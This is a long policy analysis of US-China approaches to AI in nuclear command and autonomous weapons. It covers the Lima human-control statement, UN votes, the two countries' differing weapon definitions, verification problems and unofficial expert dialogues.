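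Automation bias is one reason to expect a lower rejection rate. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research school in Singapore, adds that a model's recommendation can seem more objective than a person's. It also notes that developers have little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, and that an enemy could corrupt the data so that the system ignores certain threats. The operators might not notice until a crisis, when a leader would be approving a recommendation from a system of unknown accuracy.

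For human control to be useful, the leader would need evidence from a source that does not depend on the same software, enough time to question it, and the option to wait. The Lima statement requires none of these. A longer text could require them, but a government might not want to reveal how much time its leader has or which sensors it trusts.

### How the two sides reached the wording

The United States, Britain and France have their own, broader commitment. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they promise to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and they call this commitment long-standing.

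The verbs "inform" and "execute" extend the promise to most of the functions that the Lima statement leaves open. Early warning, intelligence analysis and option planning inform a decision, while transmission and delivery execute it. The wording still allows AI in all of these functions as long as people are involved in the critical actions, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

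In September 2024, governments discussed similar language at a summit on military AI in Seoul. About 60 of the 100 countries present endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" that included human control and involvement in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) reports that China did not endorse it, and that the White House had previously disclosed that China had refused to make a commitment on the subject. American and Chinese experts had also discussed the idea in unofficial meetings.

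China accepted the Lima sentence only two months after the Seoul summit. No public account explains why. The narrower wording may have helped, since it left China free to use AI for warning and planning. Xi may also have preferred an understanding between two presidents to a text that the United States and its allies had already adopted. The United States accepted a weaker commitment from China than it had made itself.

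### What it cost

Both countries probably gave up very little by agreeing to the sentence. Neither was known to be planning a system that would launch nuclear weapons without a human order, and few leaders would want to hand over that power. The United States already had the broader policy, and China had shown no sign of wanting such a system.

A promise is stronger evidence of a government's intentions when a government with bad intentions would have to give up more to make it. The 2024 statement required little of either side, and neither could check whether the other was complying. Suppose an American analyst was 95% sure that China had no plan for automated launch, and that China had a 90% chance of accepting the statement if it had no such plan and a 60% chance if it secretly did. China's acceptance would raise the analyst's confidence only to about 97%.

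With the same invented numbers, a refusal would have lowered it to about 83%. Considering the effect of a refusal may be a better way to understand what Lima achieved. China's reluctance during 2024 had given American officials some reason to wonder what it was planning, and the statement removed that reason without proving much about China's systems.

Two arguments suggest that the two governments gave up more by making the statement than it seems. First, the statement limits what they can do later. If AI becomes much more reliable, or a government becomes much more afraid of a surprise attack, officials who oppose automated launch can point to what their president affirmed. Second, publicly promising human control removes some of the ambiguity that can make nuclear threats more credible. Both arguments are plausible, but one sentence from a readout would probably not stop a government that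 felt threatened enough to automate its forces.

### The UN vote of 2025

The following year, Mexico proposed a resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the Lima sentence and urges other governments to make similar declarations. It also goes much further than Lima by demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems.

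The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

On 31 October 2025, after the vote in committee, France delivered a statement in which the three governments objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their own commitment to human control, which is broader than the Lima statement. This suggests that the American vote was not a retreat from Lima. Trump was president by then, so his administration clearly reaffirmed the principle, although the statement was not addressed to China.

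American opposition also reflected a dislike of UN rules for AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation warned that the broader resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

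China's reasons for abstaining are less clear. RSIS describes them as similar to those of the other nuclear-armed states but doesn't quote them. The abstention is at least consistent with the Lima statement, because a government can accept that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still not want a UN demand that covers its radars and communications.

Russia objected that the nuclear-weapon states should first discuss the subject among themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose. Many American allies, including Germany, Canada, South Korea and Japan, abstained in committee, according to the United Nations voting record. Japan wanted a better balance between the risks of AI and its opportunities.

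Some supporters had doubts about the resolution. Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons or set out concrete enough follow-up. It also thought one paragraph might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt regretted that the text had become much less ambitious during the negotiations and that the nuclear-weapon states had still rejected it. Mexico's concessions therefore weakened the resolution without winning over any nuclear-armed state.

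### What happened in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference was another chance to turn the principle into a wider commitment. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all belong to the treaty, and the conference decides by consensus. It ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conference therefore made no collective commitment on AI.

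AI does not appear to have caused the failure. Negotiators had repeatedly weakened the draft, removing criticism of Iran and North Korea and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology. A separate agreement on human control might be easier to reach, since it would not have to wait for a compromise on all these issues.

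Some evidence suggests that the narrow principle is spreading. On 19 October 2026, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. India had abstained on the much broader resolution ten months earlier. The wording of India's statement is close to the Lima sentence and does not address the same functions that sentence left out.

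The AI passages that the US and Chinese governments published in September 2026 do not mention weapons, so they neither repeat nor withdraw the Lima statement. The understanding on major military operations that Bessent described in November would certainly cover a nuclear strike, but the Lima statement is the firmer commitment because both governments published it.

### Why human control is hard to verify

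Inspectors could check the limits in New START because missiles and bombers are large objects they can count. Human control is harder to verify because it depends on software and how people use it. An inspector who watched an officer turn a key would not learn whether the officer could have refused, or whether a different program could send the same signal with nobody in the room.

Access to the software would be of limited help. A government could show inspectors one version and install another the next day. Even an honest demonstration might reveal how to jam the sensors, forge an order or delay a response, so neither military is likely to allow it. Inspectors would also need to know how a leader would behave under pressure, which they could not learn from the code.

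The owner of a system may not fully understand it either. Nuclear command systems are isolated and secret by design, which, RSIS notes, makes it especially important to verify the integrity of any AI inside them. A government could sincerely but wrongly declare that its officers can detect and override a bad recommendation.

The UN resolution proposes modest checks. Nuclear-weapon states would publish policies requiring human oversight of AI in their command systems, and would voluntarily tell other governments how they carry them out. It also calls for unspecified confidence-building measures. Published policies cannot prove compliance, but they can make a government's promise precise enough that a leak, a defector or an intelligence report could show it had been broken. That is difficult with a sentence as short as the one from Lima.

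An exchange between the United States and China could be more detailed than the 2024 statement without exposing secret software. Each side could state whether any of its systems can launch without a new human order, whether it requires warnings from two independent types of sensor, and whether losing contact with leaders changes who may give an order. The answers might be false, but they would at least establish what each government meant by human control, and the two militaries could compare them with what they already know about each other.

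Physical arrangements are easier to check than software. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, people have to move the warheads and attach them before a launch, whatever a computer recommends. Satellites may detect some of that work. India has long promoted a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Doing so would also give people more time to find an error.

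Storing warheads separately has limits for both countries. The United States relies heavily on submarines, which cannot leave their warheads in a depot while on patrol. Separate storage can also leave a small arsenal like China's more exposed to a first strike, so Beijing may become less willing to accept it as American tracking improves.

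## What each government accepts on autonomous weapons

The United States and China have both affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but neither has ruled out letting a machine choose which ship, radar or tank to attack. Their written positions on autonomous weapons are hard to compare directly because the American text is an internal policy on how to approve weapons, while the Chinese text proposes what a treaty should ban.

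### The American policy

The American rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile sent to hit a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific group. The missile would be autonomous if it were sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model.

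The directive doesn't ban either kind. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. An officer could arguably exercise enough judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch.

CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this phrase is unchanged from the 2012 version and has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the department for leaving it ambiguous. One reason to allow some flexibility is that a crew with seconds to stop a missile needs different rules from a unit searching a town for enemy soldiers. But a standard this flexible makes it very hard for China, or anyone else, to tell whether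 the United States has broken it.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. The officials check that the weapon has a legal review, protection against hacking and a plan for realistic tests. They also check that it can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator for instructions. A substantial change to a weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires new reviews.

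Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised defences that protect a crewed ship or a base from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Supervised defences for uncrewed vehicles are also exempt. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews. A crisis over Taiwan would probably qualify, so the Pentagon might skip the reviews when a malfunction could do the most damage.

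The directive is a department policy, so future Pentagon leaders could change it without a vote in Congress. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the use of military AI, and that Congress has not passed them. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command would probably send more weapons through the review process, but creating it does not by itself loosen the rules.

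### China's definition

China has asked for an international ban, but its definition would cover very few weapons. China's *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol. In 2018 China proposed five defining features of the weapons it had in mind, a definition that a journal article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls "somewhat narrow". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists the same five as features of "unacceptable" weapons:

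1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or another payload, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

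The paper suggests banning weapons that have all five features. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that the features are cumulative, so a weapon that lacks even one would not be banned. A designer could avoid the ban by adding a working off switch.

Such a ban would also add little to existing law. The law of war already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, which they could not do with a weapon that kills regardless of its target. Few commanders would want such a weapon anyway, because it might attack their own troops and they could not stop it.

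China considers a weapon acceptable if it is always under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and complies with the law of war, even if it is highly autonomous. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate these weapons, and the paper does not describe any Chinese review process.

The paper provides no rule for weapons that fit neither its "acceptable" nor its "unacceptable" category. For example, a drone that attacks only radars but cannot be recalled is outside the unacceptable category because it does not kill indiscriminately, and outside the acceptable one because nobody can suspend it.

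China does present the list as a starting point in the paper, and it asks for more precise ways to judge autonomy and evolution. It also says the features are "not limited to" these five. But if a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, a longer list would make the ban even narrower.

| | United States, 2023 directive | China, 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Governs how the Pentagon develops and uses weapons | Proposes rules for all countries |
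| Weapons it would ban | None by type | Those with all five features |
| Human role | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Ability to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time |
| Human approval of each target | Not required | Not required |
| Who checks | Senior Pentagon officials | Each country decides |

### Three weapons under both definitions

The next table applies each text to three weapons. Neither government has published these classifications, which follow from the plain wording.

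| Weapon | American directive | Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|
| A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, that finds and attacks radars | Autonomous. A new one would need both senior reviews. | Not banned, because it attacks only one type of target. Acceptable only if someone can call it off. |
| A ship's automatic missile defence, with an operator who can switch it off | Autonomous, but exempt from the senior reviews because it protects a crew from incoming missiles. | Not banned. Acceptable, because the operator can suspend it. |
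| A drone swarm that chooses targets in a set area, with a person who can abort the attack | Autonomous, and needs both reviews. It would be semi-autonomous if the operator had selected the targets. | Not banned, because a person can stop it. Acceptable if it also complies with the law of war. |

China's proposed ban would not cover any of the three. It probably wouldn't affect most of the weapons that either country plans, since armed forces generally want to be able to aim and stop what they fire. The American directive would not ban the three either, but it would at least require senior officials to examine the loitering munition and the swarm.

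An abort button can also give the swarm's operator little control over individual targets. If 60 drones each find a target within 30 seconds, the operator has half a second per target. That is enough time to cancel the whole attack, but not to check whether one of the drones has targeted a fishing boat.

If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator cannot stop the swarm. The swarm would then fail China's test for an acceptable weapon, though it still would not have all five features of an unacceptable one. The American limits on time and area might work better here, because the drones' own software could enforce them without a signal.

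### The United Nations talks

Most negotiations on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The American preference for voluntary rules predates Trump's second term. At the convention's 2021 review conference, under President Biden, the United States proposed two years of work on a code of conduct but found little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). According to the same article, China was among 40 countries that wanted a new law, but it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. Such a ban would still let countries develop and stockpile them.

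The convention's expert group has made some progress on definitions. Its working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This is much closer to the American definition than to China's five features. ThePrint reported that the draft also called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines the American term, "judgment", with the Chinese one, "control", but does not define the context.

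AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that all 128 members agreed on a text in September 2026. The United States and China therefore now share a description of the weapons they are discussing, but they have no shared obligation. Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal duties, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

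#### The November 2026 review conference

The members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers taking part. The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

The conference ended early on 21 November after giving the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate".

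Russia was the main obstacle. Diplomats accused it of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian. China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one.

#### Votes in the General Assembly

China has been less supportive in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. In November 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. China was one of eight countries that abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted in favour, as nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter* reports.

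By October 2026 the United States had moved to opposition. It was one of five countries that voted against a new resolution, while 163 voted for it and nine, again including China, abstained. The first resolution had expressed concern and requested a report, while the 2026 one called for negotiations on rules. The American change reflects both the stronger text and a new administration that dislikes UN rules for AI.

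China says it wants a legal ban, but it abstains when most countries vote to call for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

One explanation is that China would rather work through the weapons convention. China's *Working paper* (2025) says the convention plays an irreplaceable role in addressing the humanitarian problems of conventional weapons. China also has a veto there, which it lacks in the Assembly. As long as Russia and the United States resist binding rules, China can support a protocol in Geneva without much risk of having to obey it. Its support is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept, though it may be sincere.

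#### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also tried voluntary principles. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. Both powers endorsed a separate, vaguer call to action at that summit. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and press reports say both powers declined to sign the final document at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026.

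The United States is reluctant to accept even texts that would require very little. In 2025 it voted against the broader resolution on military AI, which arranged informal exchanges on the subject. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and China neither voted against it nor abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

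### Why there is a nuclear statement but no text on autonomous weapons

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is the closest the two countries have come to a bilateral agreement on autonomous weapons. Antena 3 reported that American delegates in Geneva also said Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over these weapons. But unlike after Lima, the two governments have not published matching wording.

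The military value of these weapons is probably the main reason. Both countries gave up little by agreeing to the Lima statement, but autonomous conventional weapons could help them win battles. China explained in its 2022 paper that autonomy makes weapons less dependent on people and outside support, and more likely to survive in combat. In a war over Taiwan, both militaries would expect jammed radio links and very fast attacks, and a side that had given up autonomous weapons could be at a serious disadvantage.

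In Ukraine, both sides jam the signals between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack on its own is harder to stop. As a hypothetical example, suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the links to 70 of them. If the drones need their pilots, at most 30 reach their targets. If they can guide themselves and find the right target 60% of the time, 60 do. An army might therefore accept a drone that makes more mistakes than a human pilot.

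If a pilot selects a tank and the drone follows it after losing the signal, the directive would still class the drone as semi-autonomous. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine remain under human control, and that experts see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), however, calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The dispute is partly about definitions, since the Harpy has met the American definition of an autonomous weapon for decades.

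Ukraine relies heavily on drones, yet it was among the countries in Geneva that expressed support for or openness to a new protocol. Its war is therefore a weaker argument against limits than military planners may think.

Verification is a further obstacle. The directive covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so two identical drones could be subject to different rules depending on which mode each is in. An inspector could photograph every drone on a base without learning whether a person would approve their targets. Even after an attack, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

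The Lima statement is just as hard to verify, but the two presidents could still make it because neither side would gain much by secretly automating a nuclear launch. A government that secretly broke a promise about drones could gain a real advantage, so its rival would be foolish to rely on a promise it could not check.

Finally, because the two countries define autonomous weapons differently, even a short statement would be misleading. Suppose Trump and Xi agreed to ban "fully autonomous weapons". The United States would gain almost nothing if the ban used China's definition, while the American definition would cover missile defences that protect ships' crews, and both navies would demand an exemption. The September 2026 text might help, because the two governments could use its description instead of writing their own, but they would still have to decide which of the weapons it describes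 to forbid.

### A ban, limits or no new rules

The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those designed or used to target people, and to restrict the rest. This goes well beyond China's proposal. The ICRC's proposal would forbid a swarm that targets soldiers even if someone could abort the attack, but it could allow a Harpy or a ship's missile defence under certain conditions.

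Part of the case for a ban is the moral objection that machines should not decide to kill people, however good their software is. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, says that allowing fully autonomous weapons to kill would cross a "moral red line". Egypt told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people.

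Autonomous weapons also raise practical concerns. Machines may misjudge context, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said the risks of misidentifying a target were "incredibly high", according to IBTimes UK. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that these weapons could make it harder to hold anyone accountable for unlawful killings. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get them.

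Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could block it, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. But the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. A ban without the United States, China and Russia might still make the weapons less acceptable, but it would do little to prevent an accident between American and Chinese forces.

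Limits short of a ban would let armed forces keep autonomous weapons but restrict where, for how long and against what targets they use them. The American directive already contains rules of this kind, and China's paper supports regulating acceptable weapons by category. Armed forces would give up less military value under such limits than under a ban, so the great powers are more likely to accept them. The limits are also easier to interpret loosely. A government could call an area of 10,000 square kilometres limited, or count one officer watching 500 drones as supervision.

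The United States argues against new binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Bulgarian site Vesti, citing Newsweek, it argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that the law of war already covers these weapons and that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that governments can update voluntary rules faster than a treaty as technology changes.

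The claim about civilians is plausible for some weapons, since a missile that recognises a radar may do less damage than a barrage of unguided shells. It is less convincing for a drone that must tell a soldier from a farmer. The United States also weakened its argument about speed by proposing to spend five years on the voluntary rules.

Most of this debate is about protecting civilians, a different aim from preventing a war between great powers. If an American drone mistakenly sank a Chinese patrol ship, the attack might start a war without harming any civilians. A ban on weapons that target people might not cover a drone designed to attack ships.

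A rule for this danger could be much narrower than a treaty. The United States and China could agree that, outside a war, any armed drone operating near the other's forces must have an operator who can stop it, and must hold its fire if it loses contact. Both national texts already come close to requiring such an operator. The requirement to hold fire would be harder to accept, because each side could then stop the other's drones from firing by jamming them.

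## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

Experts can try out a narrow rule for armed drones before either government has to respond to it. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, has proposed one that would require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between American and Chinese forces. His proposal appears in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of short articles by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI. Kahl no longer holds office, so his proposal does not commit the US government, but his Chinese counterparts can take it to officials in Beijing.

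### From a closed meeting to a decision

An idea usually reaches a government in four steps. Organisers choose the participants, the participants talk in private, they brief officials at home, and the officials decide whether to use what they heard.

Organisers look for people officials will listen to, such as retired generals, former diplomats and eminent scientists. Senior people on one side also attract senior people on the other. Chinese participants are harder to choose well, because outsiders may not know which institutes the leadership listens to.

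In formal sessions, Chinese participants often read prepared statements that follow the party line. They tend to speak more freely over dinner or drinks, according to Founders Pledge, whose interviewees said that real progress happens "at the bar". The report concludes that good hotels and business-class flights may be worth paying for. People who attend such meetings benefit from this conclusion, but it makes some sense because a video call has no side conversations and is easier to eavesdrop on. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, says participants can also be candid because they do not have to reach a consensus that would become public.

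Some participants then write reports or hold briefings, while others talk to former colleagues. Founders Pledge does not recommend funding dialogues that have no link to policymakers. It suggests that a scientific conference may be a better choice if the aim is only to solve a technical problem.

Unofficial dialogues appeal to governments partly because officials can ignore what they hear. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in the same dialogue as Kahl, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results. He adds that officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, so they hope outside experts will do that work.

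The best-documented case of an idea moving from unofficial dialogue to official agreement concerns US-China military talks. China cut them off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that the American side used unofficial dialogues to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to restart the talks.

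Beran's account is credible because she helped run the policy and spoke under her own name. But both governments may have wanted to resume the suspended talks even without the unofficial meetings, in which case the experts mainly saved the negotiators time and possible embarrassment.

### What unofficial talks can contribute

In Founders Pledge's report, Christian Ruhl, who manages its fund for global catastrophic risks, describes seven ways dialogues could have influence, such as floating a proposal. He does not claim to prove that dialogues work.

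Dialogues can also help by sharing information, even if some participants lie. The Americans can notice which Chinese institutes send people, who defers to whom, and whether the others listen to a scientist who worries about safety. On nuclear weapons, the United States may have more to gain, since China publishes so little. David Santoro of Pacific Forum wrote that Chinese participants typically share much less than Americans but that the United States still benefits greatly. More information will not always create trust, because the experts may discover that the other side is hostile. Ruhl counts that discovery as useful too.

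Experts can also solve technical problems for officials who lack the time or knowledge, which Ruhl calls a "diplomatic subsidy". For example, they can work out how existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea apply to uncrewed ships. They may even draft an agreement. But a small group of regular participants may settle on a poor solution, and officials may never hear from experts who disagree.

Experts who meet repeatedly come to understand both the technology and the other country. Some may later work in government, and others take what they have learned to industry. Chris Meserole, for example, helped start an AI dialogue at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and now heads the Frontier Model Forum, which works on the safety of advanced AI.

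Unofficial talks can also preserve contacts when an election brings in a government with less interest in dialogue. Officials who lose their jobs can join the experts and continue the work. This is less useful if the new administration distrusts all the participants, and Ruhl thinks some dialogues lean slightly left. He recommends including more conservatives, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate.

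Ruhl thinks dialogues can best influence policy by raising the priority of a danger that busy officials have neglected. Foreign donors often cannot fund policy groups in China, but they can pay for a meeting where Chinese scientists hear about a risk and take the concern home. If American experts keep arriving with research on AI misuse, their Chinese counterparts may start their own to avoid embarrassment. Ruhl argues that a centralised state can be surprisingly open to such influence, because a top leader who takes up an idea can overcome resistance lower down. He bases this on studies of the Soviet Union and calls their relevance to China a major uncertainty.

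There is little statistical evidence that unofficial dialogues work. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks supported it. But organisers may choose disputes that are easier to settle, so Ruhl considers this weak evidence. He also chooses not to rely on well-known research in which contact between groups slightly reduced prejudice (an average correlation of −0.215). Much of that research concerned situations such as students of different races sharing a room, and two states may have a real conflict of interest even if their experts get on well.

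### A warning before the 2020 election

The remaining route is to carry messages in a crisis. Ruhl gives an example from the summer of 2020, when some people in the Chinese military apparently believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. They feared an "October surprise", an event staged shortly before the US presidential election in November to influence the result.

A former American policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time told Ruhl that Chinese officials were so worried about an American attack that they sent signals through unofficial and semi-official dialogues with American institutions. These warnings reached senior Pentagon leaders, who then used the official telephone link between the two militaries to assure their counterparts that no attack was coming. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly told China's General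 Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

If this account is right, the Americans learned through the dialogues that Chinese officers feared an attack, which they had not learned through the telephone link alone. Chinese officers could presumably have called the Pentagon, but they would have had to admit their fear directly to the country they expected to attack them. It may have been easier to let a scholar mention it. The telephone link was still necessary, because no scholar could have made a credible promise on behalf of the American military.

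The only evidence that the dialogues played a role is the account of this one unnamed former official, who did not identify the meetings or the people who passed on the warning. American intelligence agencies may also have detected the Chinese fears, in which case Milley might have called anyway. Someone in Beijing could have exaggerated the alarm to discourage American exercises. The episode is a good reason to investigate whether dialogues can help in a crisis, but it is too poorly documented to show that they prevented a war.

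### Brookings and Tsinghua

The dialogue in which Kahl and Edelman take part is the best documented of those on AI. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing organise it. According to *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (Brookings, 2025), Brookings suggested the dialogue to the head of CISS, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, at a conference in Beijing in July 2019. The first round followed in October. Kahl now leads the American delegation.

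The organisers worried about an arms race in military AI. They started with two countries because they thought rules agreed between the leading powers could later spread to others, as some nuclear norms had done. For the first few years they published nothing about the meetings.

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole considers these memos among the dialogue's most useful results. If American officials think their Chinese rivals do not understand the dangers, they may conclude that China will rush ahead and that the United States must do the same. A Chinese memo that describes the dangers accurately weakens this argument. Meserole believes the memos helped to counter calls for faster deployment, but he did not name a weapon that either country delayed as a result.

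The participants also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, began with simple stories about accidents involving AI weapons and later added disinformation and nuclear use. She deliberately made it impossible to tell which country was responsible for the accident. When the experts met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choice of subject showed what it feared most.

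#### The glossary

The experts soon found that they were using the same words to mean different things. In September 2023 a working group discussed 25 terms that appeared on both sides' lists and planned to publish a joint glossary, according to CISS (2023). In August 2024 the two teams instead published separate glossaries. According to Brookings, the aim was for each side to understand precisely what the other meant. The Chinese version, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), starts with the word "weapon".

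Two glossaries are a more modest result than one, but they may be more accurate, because a single definition of "autonomy" could hide the differences between the two countries' weapons policies. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher in the working group, said that the experts discussing "meaningful human control" also tried to understand why their definitions differed. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, pointed out that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty took ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

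The work has since moved from weapons to the risks of AI in general. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). At the 13th round, in Dubai that November, they discussed how to rank AI risks and what "loss of control" means, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

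#### Proposals for the two militaries

In the same set of articles as Kahl's proposal, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides an AI crisis into four phases. A malfunction or a human decision starts it, a military system acts, the action does harm, and the harmed state responds. Governments would ideally begin with the most dangerous crises, ranked by probability multiplied by harm, but Sisson notes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. She suggests instead either counting how many plausible scenarios involve each kind of system or starting with the systems closest to deployment.

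Kahl turns this into practical steps. The two militaries could agree on categories for malfunctions, notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, and exchange their principles for testing AI without sharing code. They could agree on how to check that a message on a crisis line is not an AI-generated fake. He also wants a promise added to the Lima statement that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

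Sun Chenghao of CISS supports some similar measures. He wants the militaries to record errors by type, give notice before they deploy certain systems, and find ways to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack during a crisis. He also wants the powers to agree to ban some military uses of AI completely. Xiao puts more emphasis on political trust and criticises American export controls. Each author wrote separately, so the articles are not an agreement between the two delegations, let alone the two governments. The ideas that both Kahl and Sun support, such as early notice and shared categories of error, seem the most promising for officials to take up.

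#### What the dialogue has achieved

Kahl said the dialogue had identified human control of nuclear launch decisions as an area of agreement before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has joined unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that the Lima statement was possible only because of years of such talks. Both men know the subject well, but they took part in the work they are judging.

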